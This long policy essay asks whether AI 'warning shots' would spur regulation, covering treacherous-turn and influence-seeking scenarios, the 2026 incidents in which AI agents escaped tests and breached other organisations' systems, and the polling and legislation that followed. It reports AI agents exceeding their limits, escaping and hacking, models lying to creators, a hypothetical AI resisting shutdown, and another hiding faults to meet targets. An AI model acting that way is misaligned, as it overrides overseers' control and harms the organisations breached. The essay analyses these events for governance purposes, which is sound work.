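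Natural disasters are a useful comparison because governments do not cause earthquakes. In *Emergencies* (2022), Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that, among disasters of similar severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. Rights also suffered more where governments could easily declare an emergency. They had not expected the finding on deaths, and thought the most likely explanation was that some governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. This does not prove that emergency powers cause more deaths, because countries with different constitutions also differ in other ways, but it weakens the argument that a stronger executive will protect people better.

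*Pandemic backsliding* (2021), by Amanda Edgell and colleagues, compared 144 countries during COVID-19 and found no sign that those which violated democratic standards had lower death rates. The details of each country's laws also matter a lot.

| Country | Limits on the powers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| France, after the Paris attacks of 2015 | Parliament had to renew them | It did so six times, then put versions of several into ordinary law in 2017 |
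| Hungary, March 2020 | No end date on rule by decree | The government gave them up in June, but declared new emergencies later, including one in 2022 over the war in Ukraine |
| United Kingdom, March 2020 | Two-year limit and a vote every six months | Most of the Coronavirus Act's temporary powers lapsed on time |
| New Zealand, March 2020 | Courts, and a committee chaired by the opposition leader | A court ruled that the order to stay at home had been unlawful for its first nine days |

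French officials used emergency powers declared in response to terrorism to put about two dozen climate activists under house arrest before the Paris climate summit. Britain's limits on emergency powers were also weaker than they look, because ministers made most lockdown rules under a 1984 public health law, often before Parliament had voted on them. An end date is therefore useful, but somebody outside the government also needs access to the evidence and the authority to stop the government.

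### Who gets the blame

Bush's approval rating rose sharply after the attacks of 2001 but fell to about 40 per cent after Hurricane Katrina, when many Americans blamed his administration for the slow rescue. Attacks do not always help governments. In March 2004, three days before an election in Spain, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. The government blamed Basque separatists and kept doing so as the evidence pointed to Islamist extremists. Many voters thought it was hiding the truth, and it lost the election.

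Whom people blame helps determine what they ask for. When they blame a company, as after the Exxon Valdez spill, they can demand compensation and regulation. Blaming a foreign enemy makes retaliation more popular, as the experiments on cyber-attacks found, and makes it easier to portray critics of the government as disloyal. Blame does not fully explain why leaders gain support after a shock, because many became more popular in the first weeks of COVID-19, when there was no attacker.

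Rival states can agree to limit a dangerous technology when they see the hazard as shared, as they did with nuclear testing. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons, and protests spread as scientists found radioactive fallout in milk and children's teeth. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

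The test ban succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed, even though the technology and the rivals were the same. Fallout from either side's tests could harm children in both countries, and each government could detect the other's tests without sending inspectors. The ban also required much less than the plan would have. Both countries continued testing underground, and the arms race went on. Public pressure helped end a shared harm but did not make either side give up its weapons.

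Leaders have some freedom to treat a shock as a shared hazard or blame it on a rival. COVID-19 was a shared hazard, but American politicians could also describe it as China's fault, and Chinese officials suggested that the American army had brought it to Wuhan. An AI incident could be just as ambiguous. If an AI agent made by an American company shut down a Chinese port, the company might call it a software fault while officials in Beijing suspected sabotage. If Chinese engineers had seen the same fault in their own models, both governments would have a reason to share what they knew. But politicians might assign blame within hours, before investigators had read the agent's logs, and would then find it embarrassing to change their minds.

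## The dispute over AI warning shots

People who study the dangers of advanced AI disagree about whether an early disaster would help prevent a later, larger one. Some expect governments to do little until a disaster happens. Others think a useful warning may never come, that few people would understand it if it did, or that governments can act without one.

### How the idea developed

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described two ways people could gradually lose control of AI. In one, companies and governments use AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or lower reported crime, which drift away from what people want. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong. In the other, some AI systems come to seek influence, and behave well only while that helps them gain it.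 A few might fail early and visibly. For example, an automated company might run off with the money, or a law-enforcement system might defend itself when officials tried to switch it off.

Christiano expected people to understand this danger in general terms but to find it hard to measure and expensive to reduce, so they might not respond "until we have a clear warning shot". He also thought that if engineers are good at fixing small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones before a failure too large to recover from. Governments could then lack the evidence that would have persuaded them to act.

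Earlier writers often assumed there would be no warning. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to win. Clumsy early attempts now seem more likely. Companies replace their models every few months, so a model that was trying to escape might act before it was ready. Models are also much better at some tasks than others, so one might misjudge its chances.

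The term "warning shot" had spread well beyond specialists by July 2026. That month, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called the breach a warning shot, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*.

### Waiting for a disaster

People who think a disaster will be necessary argue that the danger is too abstract to compete with the money and power that AI already offers. Russell told NDTV that nearly all the heads of the leading companies had admitted the risk was enormous. According to Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, the unnamed executive who made the remark about Chernobyl called a disaster the best case because he thought governments would otherwise not step in at all. A company that stopped alone would lose its investors. Noema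 reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said they would like to stop, but only if everyone else does.

The most careful version of this argument comes from Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that the United States has no incentive to limit its AI industry by treaty, while China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models. A crisis, they say, could break this deadlock by forcing quick decisions and weakening the people who usually block them. Wilkinson and colleagues do not want a crisis, and call their approach "explicitly second-best".

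Their strongest example is the financial crisis of 2007–08, after which governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter bank capital rules, known as Basel III. Wilkinson and colleagues think this worked because the crisis hurt all the major economies, experts broadly agreed on what had happened, and capable institutions already had the authority to act. Their claims about WannaCry are less convincing. They credit the attack with strengthening national cyber agencies and clarifying international norms, but Britain had opened its National Cyber Security Centre the year before, and governments had agreed on the norms in 2015.

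A disaster might also fail to convince the people who doubt the danger. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) asked a small group of sceptics what would change their minds. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction by 2100 at about 0.1 per cent. If AI caused a series of disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage, they expected to raise their estimate only to about 0.25 per cent. They expected a larger increase, to about 1 per cent, if evaluators found that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being switched off.

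The questions were hypothetical, and some sceptics may have assumed that a disaster would lead governments to make AI safer. A person can also support regulation without expecting extinction. But the answers suggest that a good test result could persuade some sceptics more than a large number of deaths would. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei similarly wrote that much stronger action would depend on better evidence of imminent, concrete danger and on knowing enough about it to write workable rules.

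### Warnings that never come or mislead

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that an AI system capable of defeating humanity would not first make a clumsy attempt that people could survive. They conclude that any disaster that leaves time to respond will probably involve a weaker system, and that people may draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies could argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

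Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI companies would learn the technical lesson. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes and change the design. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

People's expectations have shifted too. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, some people said around 2010 that the world would surely take notice if an AI system lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the response as "a collective shrug". Their main example of a wasted warning is COVID-19. They argue that even a small chance that a laboratory accident had caused the pandemic should have led governments to ban research that makes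 viruses more dangerous, yet such research was continuing in most of the world in August 2025.

Another MIRI researcher estimated that an early warning shot had an 85 per cent chance of making no major difference, a 12 per cent chance of making matters much worse and a 3 per cent chance of making them much better. The researcher stressed that these numbers were unreliable.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, makes a more political case in *Against Wake-Up Calls*. Safeguards may stop most amateurs from misusing AI, so the first visible harm could come from skilled, determined people who are willing to do a lot of damage. Investigators may discover AI's role only after public attention has moved on. The first shock could also be about something else, such as a faked video that causes a stock market panic. Leicht thinks the first shock will matter most because it will force politicians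 who have no opinion about AI to form one. By the time a more relevant disaster happens, they will have taken sides and passed laws.

The best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is in their own essay. They accept that politicians could use a minor AI disaster to bring about the ban on superintelligence that they want, even if superintelligence had not caused the disaster, provided enough politicians were ready. They compare this to the United States overthrowing the government of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Iraq had not carried out the attacks, but some US officials already wanted to overthrow its government.

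The Hugging Face breach also fits their prediction only partly. It did involve a system far weaker than a superintelligence. But nobody had told the models to attack the company, so it was hard to blame a human criminal. Soares himself used the breach to argue against making AI smarter, and told the Associated Press that stopping would probably require global collaboration (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026), *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*).

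### Eight criteria for a useful warning

Researchers who share MIRI's goal of halting frontier AI have proposed eight criteria for an effective warning shot. The table applies them, with rough judgements, to a hypothetical case in which a small group uses AI to design a virus that kills two million people.

| Criterion | What it means | The AI-assisted pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | It has a realistic chance of happening | Uncertain, because safeguards may stop the group |
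| Timely | It happens early enough to change course | Uncertain, because governments may be too busy with the pandemic while companies keep developing AI |
| Visceral | People feel its effects strongly | Yes |
| Sudden | It happens quickly enough to stand out | Yes |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to change their minds | Yes, for most people |
| Attributed to AI | People believe AI was to blame | Probably not |
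| Backlash | It makes people want less AI development, not more | Probably not |
| Response available | A suitable policy is ready and has influential supporters | Partly |

Investigators would find it difficult to prove that AI helped to design a virus, because the virus need not contain any sign of it. The company that provided the AI model might have records, but a careful group could split its questions among several accounts, or download a model and run it privately. The company would also have a reason to keep quiet. Even if investigators proved that AI was involved, scientists would probably be using AI to develop a vaccine at the same time, so AI would look like part of the solution. The proposals closest to being ready, such as requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders, would regulate biology rather than AI.

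The pandemic would therefore fail as a warning about superintelligence despite killing two million people. But under the proposed criteria, a warning succeeds only if it leads to action that makes a real difference to the risk of extinction. A law on screening DNA orders would not meet that standard, though it might prevent the next pandemic.

Each added condition lowers the chance of success, as does each added step from event to agreement. If an event has happened and five independent conditions must still hold, each with a 60 per cent chance, the chance that all five hold is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent.

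The chance is higher if the conditions tend to occur together. Imagine that half the time the public is already worried about AI and officials are well prepared, and each condition then has a 90 per cent chance. The other half of the time, each has a 30 per cent chance. The average for each condition is still 60 per cent, but the chance that all five hold is now about 30 per cent:

½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.30

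If the five conditions always occurred together, the chance would be 60 per cent. But they can also work against one another, which could push the chance below 8 per cent. For example, a more destructive event is more likely to shock people but also more likely to come too late.

There may also be more than one warning. If ten independent events each had an 8 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 55 per cent. But real events are not independent. If Leicht is right about the first shock, each later one would be less likely to succeed. The chance could instead rise if a run of similar incidents convinces people that the incidents share an underlying fault, as two air crashes in a year did for the experts Kingdon interviewed.

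### Whether people would understand a warning

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development object to waiting for a disaster to build support. They argue that an event works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean. Suppose an AI system schedules repairs for several railways and hides track faults to meet its targets. Three trains derail in two months. Newspapers blame the first derailment on the weather, the second on poor maintenance and the third on sabotage. When investigators find the common cause a year later, the railway companies promise to replace the software, and few people connect the deaths with the risks of more advanced AI.

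The campaigners conclude that they should explain the danger now, as they would if no warning were coming. They also think it is wrong to hope for a disaster when they are trying to prevent one, especially since the victims' deaths might achieve nothing.

The argument over the Hugging Face breach supports their point about interpretation. Within a week of the news, technology companies were presenting open-source AI as a defence against such attacks (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) argued that self-serving hype about the breach was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

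The public may need less preparation than the campaigners suggest. Students in England did not need to understand algorithms to see that their grades were unfair, and most Americans had paid little attention to the drug bill of 1938. FDA officials knew what they wanted and used the poisonings to get it. It might matter more that a few hundred officials and legislators understand a warning than that millions of voters do, at least when the remedy is technical. A halt to advanced AI would be a much larger demand and would probably need wide public support.

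People can also plan for a disaster without hoping for one. But the moral objection has a practical side, because people who see small disasters as useful may try less hard to prevent them. Christiano's complication makes this tempting, since each small failure that engineers prevent is one fewer warning. Companies could reduce the problem by reporting their near misses, which would give officials evidence without anybody being hurt. Leicht points out that near misses rarely make national headlines, so the reports would probably do more to inform regulators than to mobilise the public.

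### Acting without a disaster

Other researchers think that governments can act before anybody dies. Politicians could usually wait for a drug to poison someone or a tanker to run aground before acting, because their own lives were not at stake. Advanced AI might kill them too, or take away their power. These researchers argue that politicians who understood this would treat it as seriously as a possible war. They think most people are inattentive to the danger rather than indifferent to it, and that campaigners can get their attention. Job losses could also turn voters against AI without any accident.

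Supporters of this view point to nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had exploded one. But the American and British governments responded by building the bomb, because they feared that Germany would get it first. A leader who sees AI as a threat may likewise decide it is safest to develop it before a rival does. Amodei and Hassabis, for example, accept that the danger is serious and still lead companies that are racing to develop AI. Leaders' fear for their own safety leads to restraint only when they believe that AI would be dangerous whoever built it and expect their rivals to hold back too.

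The release of ChatGPT is better evidence that governments can respond without a disaster. OpenAI made the chatbot public on 30 November 2022, and by a widely quoted estimate it had 100 million users about two months later. Many people were surprised when they saw for themselves what AI could do.

Over the next year, thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. President Biden ordered developers of such systems to share safety test results with the government. In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. Britain and the United States also set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models.

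Much of this had little lasting effect. No company paused because of the letter, the Bletchley declaration was not binding, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The most durable result was in the European Union, which added duties to its AI Act for makers of general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. The European Commission had proposed the act in April 2021, and member governments had been discussing general-purpose AI before ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT therefore opened a policy window that the EU could use because it already had a bill.

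A demonstration can also make people want more of a technology, as Sputnik did. ChatGPT helped create both the pressure to regulate AI and the commercial race that made regulation harder. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion, and Google hurried to release a rival chatbot.

### Preparing in advance

People who disagree about the value of a disaster mostly agree that governments should prepare for one. Wilkinson and colleagues propose "off-the-shelf" treaties, which governments would draft in calm conditions and adopt quickly in a crisis. The drafts would settle the main duties and divide the rest into parts, and negotiators would choose the parts that suited the event. Their model is the Montreal Protocol's 2016 Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, gases that replaced CFCs but warm the climate. American officials had a full draft of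 the amendment years before governments agreed to it.

Wilkinson and colleagues would let governments postpone difficult questions, including enforcement and who should bear the costs, to make early drafting easier. This is a serious weakness, because a draft AI treaty without enforcement could be as hard to finish after a crisis as the pandemic agreement, which still lacks its postponed annex.

Governments could also agree on "red lines", or levels or types of risk they consider unacceptable. Crossing one would trigger a planned response, such as a duty to report a threat. This would work only if governments used the same definition of an incident. Including near misses in the definition would give officials earlier warning, but also more false alarms.

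Within each country, Wilkinson and colleagues want emergency powers that take effect automatically when preset conditions are met. Officials could demand data from a company quickly or temporarily restrict an AI system, subject to the courts and strict transparency rules. Given the record of emergency powers, these should also have an end date and independent oversight. Companies would build in "kill switches" to shut their systems down and automatic "circuit breakers" that stop a model from producing especially dangerous output.

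Somebody also has to establish what happened before rival explanations take hold. Leicht calls for much more capacity to trace harms, from small crimes to catastrophes, back to AI. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest giving this kind of work to the AI safety institutes, which already have testing agreements with leading companies, and creating joint response teams of experts from allied countries. A conclusion shared by several governments is harder to dismiss as one country's propaganda, though a team made up only of American allies would be unlikely to convince China.

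The institutes would need stronger legal protection to do this well. Their agreements with companies may not give them the right to see an agent's logs after an accident, when a company has the most to hide. A government can also dismiss investigators who embarrass it or whom it no longer wants. The US government dismissed the members of its Cyber Safety Review Board in 2025. A law could give investigators fixed terms in office and the power to demand evidence.

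Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend that governments prepare without slowing AI down, by avoiding heavy regulation for now while building their ability to act later. This should be easier to pass than strict limits, because companies lose little by it. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that governments should act now, since a clear signal to use that ability may never come.

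Campaigners also need to prepare. *The Pre-Positioning Problem* applies Kingdon's ideas to AI and stresses that campaigners need not only proposals but also relationships with the people who will hear them. It finds very little research on how campaigners should communicate when a policy window opens. Their opponents can prepare too. Dozens of technology companies joined the campaign for open-source AI within days of the Hugging Face news, and most of them had lobbyists and a message long before the breach.

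## Public opinion and national politics after the 2026 AI agent incidents

Between July and September 2026, four leading AI companies acknowledged that their AI agents had got into other organisations' computer systems. Nobody is known to have been hurt. The incidents are therefore a fair test of whether a warning shot can change opinion and policy, but weak evidence about how a deadly disaster would affect them.

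### The incidents

In each case, agents acted outside the limits people had set for a test or training run. Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* lists the main disclosures.

| Made public | Company | What happened | When it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Breach of Hugging Face | By mid-July |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Breaches of three organisations | Not given |
| 5 August | Meta | Breach of another company | Not given |
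| 18 September | Google | Breaches of three companies | May |
| 24 September | OpenAI | Entry to an Australian government portal for health statistics | 18 June |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Unexpected use of several US government websites, with no sign of a breach | Not given |

Also on 25 September, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models the next day. On 28 September it delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns. No regulator appears to have ordered either step.

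Critics of the industry blame many of these events on security lapses by the companies. They have a good case, because one contractor, Irregular, was running the tests involved in the Google, Meta and Anthropic incidents, and Meta attributed its breach to a "misconfiguration". If one contractor's mistake explains several breaches, the problem is less widespread than the number of companies involved suggests. Anthropic's models were also carrying out a hacking exercise people had assigned them. The critics' explanation is less complete for OpenAI, which said its models had taken actions it did not intend.

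This disagreement affects what people ask governments to do. Those who blame poor security will want stricter rules for testing, while people who blame the models may want limits on building more powerful ones.

The number of incidents depends on the definition. Anthropic found its three breaches by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, a rate of about one in 47,000. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites an account of tens of thousands of incidents in which the leading companies' agents misbehaved. Both figures could be right if most of those incidents were much less serious than a breach.

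The public sometimes learned of breaches months after they happened. Australians heard about the one in their country after 98 days, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose it. Google confirmed its breaches about four months after they happened, following an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. Companies and journalists therefore strongly influenced when the breaches could become focusing events. Several became public within one week in late September.

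### Did the disclosures change opinion?

Only polls that asked the same question before and after 21 July can show that the disclosures changed opinion. Quinnipiac University asked Americans in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) describes the result as "little changed". Gallup asks workers every year about technology and their jobs, and *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a clear rise in that fear.

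Two other widely quoted polls each have a figure from either before or after the date, but not both. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports the Pew Research Center's figure. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the figure from AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago.

| Pollster | Answer | Before 21 July | After 21 July | Change |
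|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (19–23 March) | 53% (24–27 September) | −2 points |
| Gallup | Worried that technology could make own job obsolete (workers only) | 20% (2025) | 27% (2026) | +7 points |
| Pew | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 52% (22–28 June) | Not reported | Unknown |
| AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | Not reported | 64% (24–28 September) | Unknown |

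Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 people in March and 1,202 in September. For samples of this size, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about six points to a rise of about two. The true interval is somewhat wider because pollsters weight their samples to match the population, but the poll would probably still have detected a large rise. The September interviews took place in the week when OpenAI's agents were most in the news, so any increase in pessimism about AI in daily life caused by the incidents should have been visible then.

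That question may be a poor measure of the incidents' effect, though. A break-in at a company that most people have never heard of does not affect their daily lives, and someone could become more afraid of losing control of AI while still finding it useful at work. In September, 73 per cent of respondents told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That question would have been a better measure, but there is no March figure to compare it with.

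Pew finished its interviews in June, before the Hugging Face news, but published the result on 16 September, eight weeks after the news, so the poll can easily look like a reaction to it. Four of the five surveys in Roser's main comparison ended before OpenAI's announcement. In the fifth, which Ipsos ran afterwards, on 9–13 October, 17 per cent of Americans called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 per cent called it "extremely good".

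Pew's earlier surveys also show that people were already worried. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 52 per cent in August 2023, and was still 52 per cent in June 2026. Opinion can therefore move quickly when people experience a new technology themselves. The largest recorded jump in concern came about three years before the agent incidents.

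YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. In its poll of 18–21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov recruits from people who have signed up to take surveys, and Roser left such polls out because they can give very biased results. But if the same bias affects every wave, a rise from one wave to the next can still be real. YouGov asked how serious the risks are, while Quinnipiac asked about daily life, so both findings could be correct.

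More people told Quinnipiac they were worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about autonomous agents (33 per cent). Most Americans also worry that AI models will act by themselves to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, but they would rather slow AI development than stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what companies should do, 47 per cent chose slowing down and 30 per cent chose stopping work on powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.

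People often hold several of these worries at once. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a truck driver in Minnesota said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, then brought up the killer robots in *The Terminator*. He added that he could do nothing to control what happened.

### From concern to action

Many people who are worried about AI do not treat it as a priority when they vote. AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults on 8–12 October which issues were among the most important to their vote. The economy came first (85 per cent), followed by the cost of living (84), health care (69) and the war with Iran (64), according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Only 35 per cent chose AI. Respondents could choose several issues, so the share who would have put AI first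 was probably much smaller.

Gallup's results were similar. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war were voters' top priorities. In the same survey, 30 per cent of registered voters said the construction of data centres, which house the computers that run AI, was extremely important to their vote.

People who cared about AI had no obvious party to vote for. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job. Before the Hugging Face disclosure, the Pew Research Center had found that 51 per cent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. The 51 and 39 per cent figures are not directly comparable, because Pew measured agreement with the parties and AP-NORC measured trust in them.

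Public protest seems to have been small. A photograph published with Ortutay and Sanders' article shows a few people holding up signs outside New York's City Hall on 5 October, before a council hearing on AI safety. No protests comparable to West Germany's anti-nuclear demonstrations are known to have followed the incidents.

The four conditions that helped earlier victims to organise partly explain this. Campaigners could easily name the companies responsible. But the immediate victims were other organisations, so there was no group of injured people whose families could testify. Campaigners also disagreed over whether to demand better security, independent testing or a halt.

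Data centres meet the conditions much better because they have neighbours, a known owner and usually a local authority that can refuse permission. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72 per cent opposed having one in their community and 21 per cent supported it. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at the university, told EconoTimes that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) also found majority opposition nationally. People might join a campaign against a local data centre because they fear rogue agents, or only because they are worried about noise or electricity bills.

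### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and will take control in January 2027. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, mainly on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. The firm did not identify loss of control over agents as a main theme.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. An issue can worry most people and still decide few elections. Suppose 100,000 people vote in a district and 5,000 of them choose mainly on AI. If those 5,000 split 55 to 45 in favour of one candidate, that candidate gains a margin of 500 votes, or half a percentage point, which would change the result only in a very close race.

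An issue can influence politicians without deciding elections. Transformer reported that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and groups in favour of AI safety did well. These results may make other candidates less afraid of the industry's money. They are weaker evidence that safety campaigns won votes, because a group can improve its record by supporting candidates who were likely to win anyway.

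According to Transformer, the election result made strong AI legislation much more likely, and WilmerHale expected hearings and subpoenas. But President Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds majority in both houses. The voters who elected the new majority were concerned mostly with the economy, so if Congress passes an AI law in 2027, the agent incidents will be only part of the reason.

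### State investigations

State officials acted quickly because they already had the legal powers they needed. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking it to preserve all its records of the Hugging Face breach. They said the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. Such letters are useful early in an investigation because a company may otherwise routinely delete computer logs.

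Alabama's attorney general followed on 20 August with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in early September and issued a subpoena on 30 September. By then he was investigating multiple "incidents", and Dempsey notes that he was also monitoring whether the wider industry was obeying California law. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces national consumer protection law, also opened an investigation.

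A state can demand a company's test logs, which campaigners can't obtain, and may eventually publish what it finds. The investigations do not create new safety duties, although a settlement could. Dempsey warns that much of the activity after the breach "may be churn", but says some of the cybersecurity work "could have bite".

Legislators wrote California's AI safety law, SB 53, with dangers like the Hugging Face breach in mind. The law had taken effect in January 2026, but it may not have required anyone to report the breach, since nobody was hurt.

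### Bills in Congress

The first bill came two days after OpenAI's announcement. On 23 July, members of the House of Representatives unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, though some were meant to help the industry grow (see Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The most relevant ones had sponsors from both parties, as Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, explains:

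- Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wanted companies to build a kill switch that a person could operate into their AI systems.
- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems.
- Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, were promoting a broader regulatory bill called the Frontier Act.

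Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill in September 2025, ten months before the Hugging Face disclosure. In 2026, acting as what Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, they wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote and argued that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do.

Two Republicans, Senate majority leader John Thune and commerce committee chair Ted Cruz, were meanwhile negotiating a separate bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator. Their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises these terms from Reuters' reporting. The negotiators had published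 no text by 14 September and were still arguing over who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have.

The draft would also override state AI laws. Supporters of a single national rule argue that companies should not have to follow different requirements in each state. But Congress could replace the states' rules with weaker ones. If the final law defined catastrophic risk narrowly and did not require incident reports, companies might have fewer obligations in California than they have now. A similar dispute over state law held up oil spill legislation until the Exxon Valdez disaster, and Congress then let the states keep their rules.

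Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, indicated that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the election. He said that Congress should "not smother American innovation". On 14 September President Trump posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX". He also opposed slowing AI development because he thought it would give China an advantage. In AP-NORC's poll later that month, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI.

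In the same month, a voluntary agreement was reached at the White House. Voluntary promises can have some legal force in the United States, because regulators may decide that a company that publicly breaks its word has deceived consumers. But a company can usually withdraw from such an agreement or interpret it in its own favour, and nobody can make it join. Seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the Biden White House in July 2023, but these did not prevent the incidents of 2026.

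On 19 November, 26 House members announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group that will promote legislation. Seven of the founders were Republicans, which Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considers notable because the White House opposes regulation. The announcement cited the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's disclosures. The caucus plans to bring developers, independent experts and officials together to brief members after AI security incidents. These briefings could help where earlier reforms failed, by giving members an informed account of an incident before they lose interest in it.

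### Britain and the European Union

The European Union had binding rules before the incidents. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement, the European Commission gained the power to fine these companies. The breach did not prompt this change, because the EU had fixed the timetable in 2024.

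Under an accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, companies should report within five days a serious cybersecurity breach involving one of their models. It is less clear whether this covers a model that a company is still testing and has not released in Europe.

Britain relies mostly on voluntary testing agreements between its AI Security Institute and AI companies. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

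### What was law by 6 December

| Measure | Status on 6 December 2026 | New since 21 July? | Binding on AI companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force | No, apart from the planned start of fines | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | Yes |
| State subpoenas to OpenAI | Issued under existing law | Yes | Yes, but only to provide evidence |
| White House agreement | Voluntary | Yes | No |
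| House "kill switch" bills | Proposed | At least one | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Proposed | No | No |
| Senate draft | No text published by mid-September | Reported in September | No |
| House AI safety caucus | Informal group | Yes | No |

As far as public reports show, Congress had passed none of these bills. House Democrats called for new duties on AI companies at a hearing on 2 December, and two days later the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) still described what the party hoped to do. Judged by who must now act differently and who can enforce it, the incidents had led to demands for evidence but no new American safety law in four and a half months.

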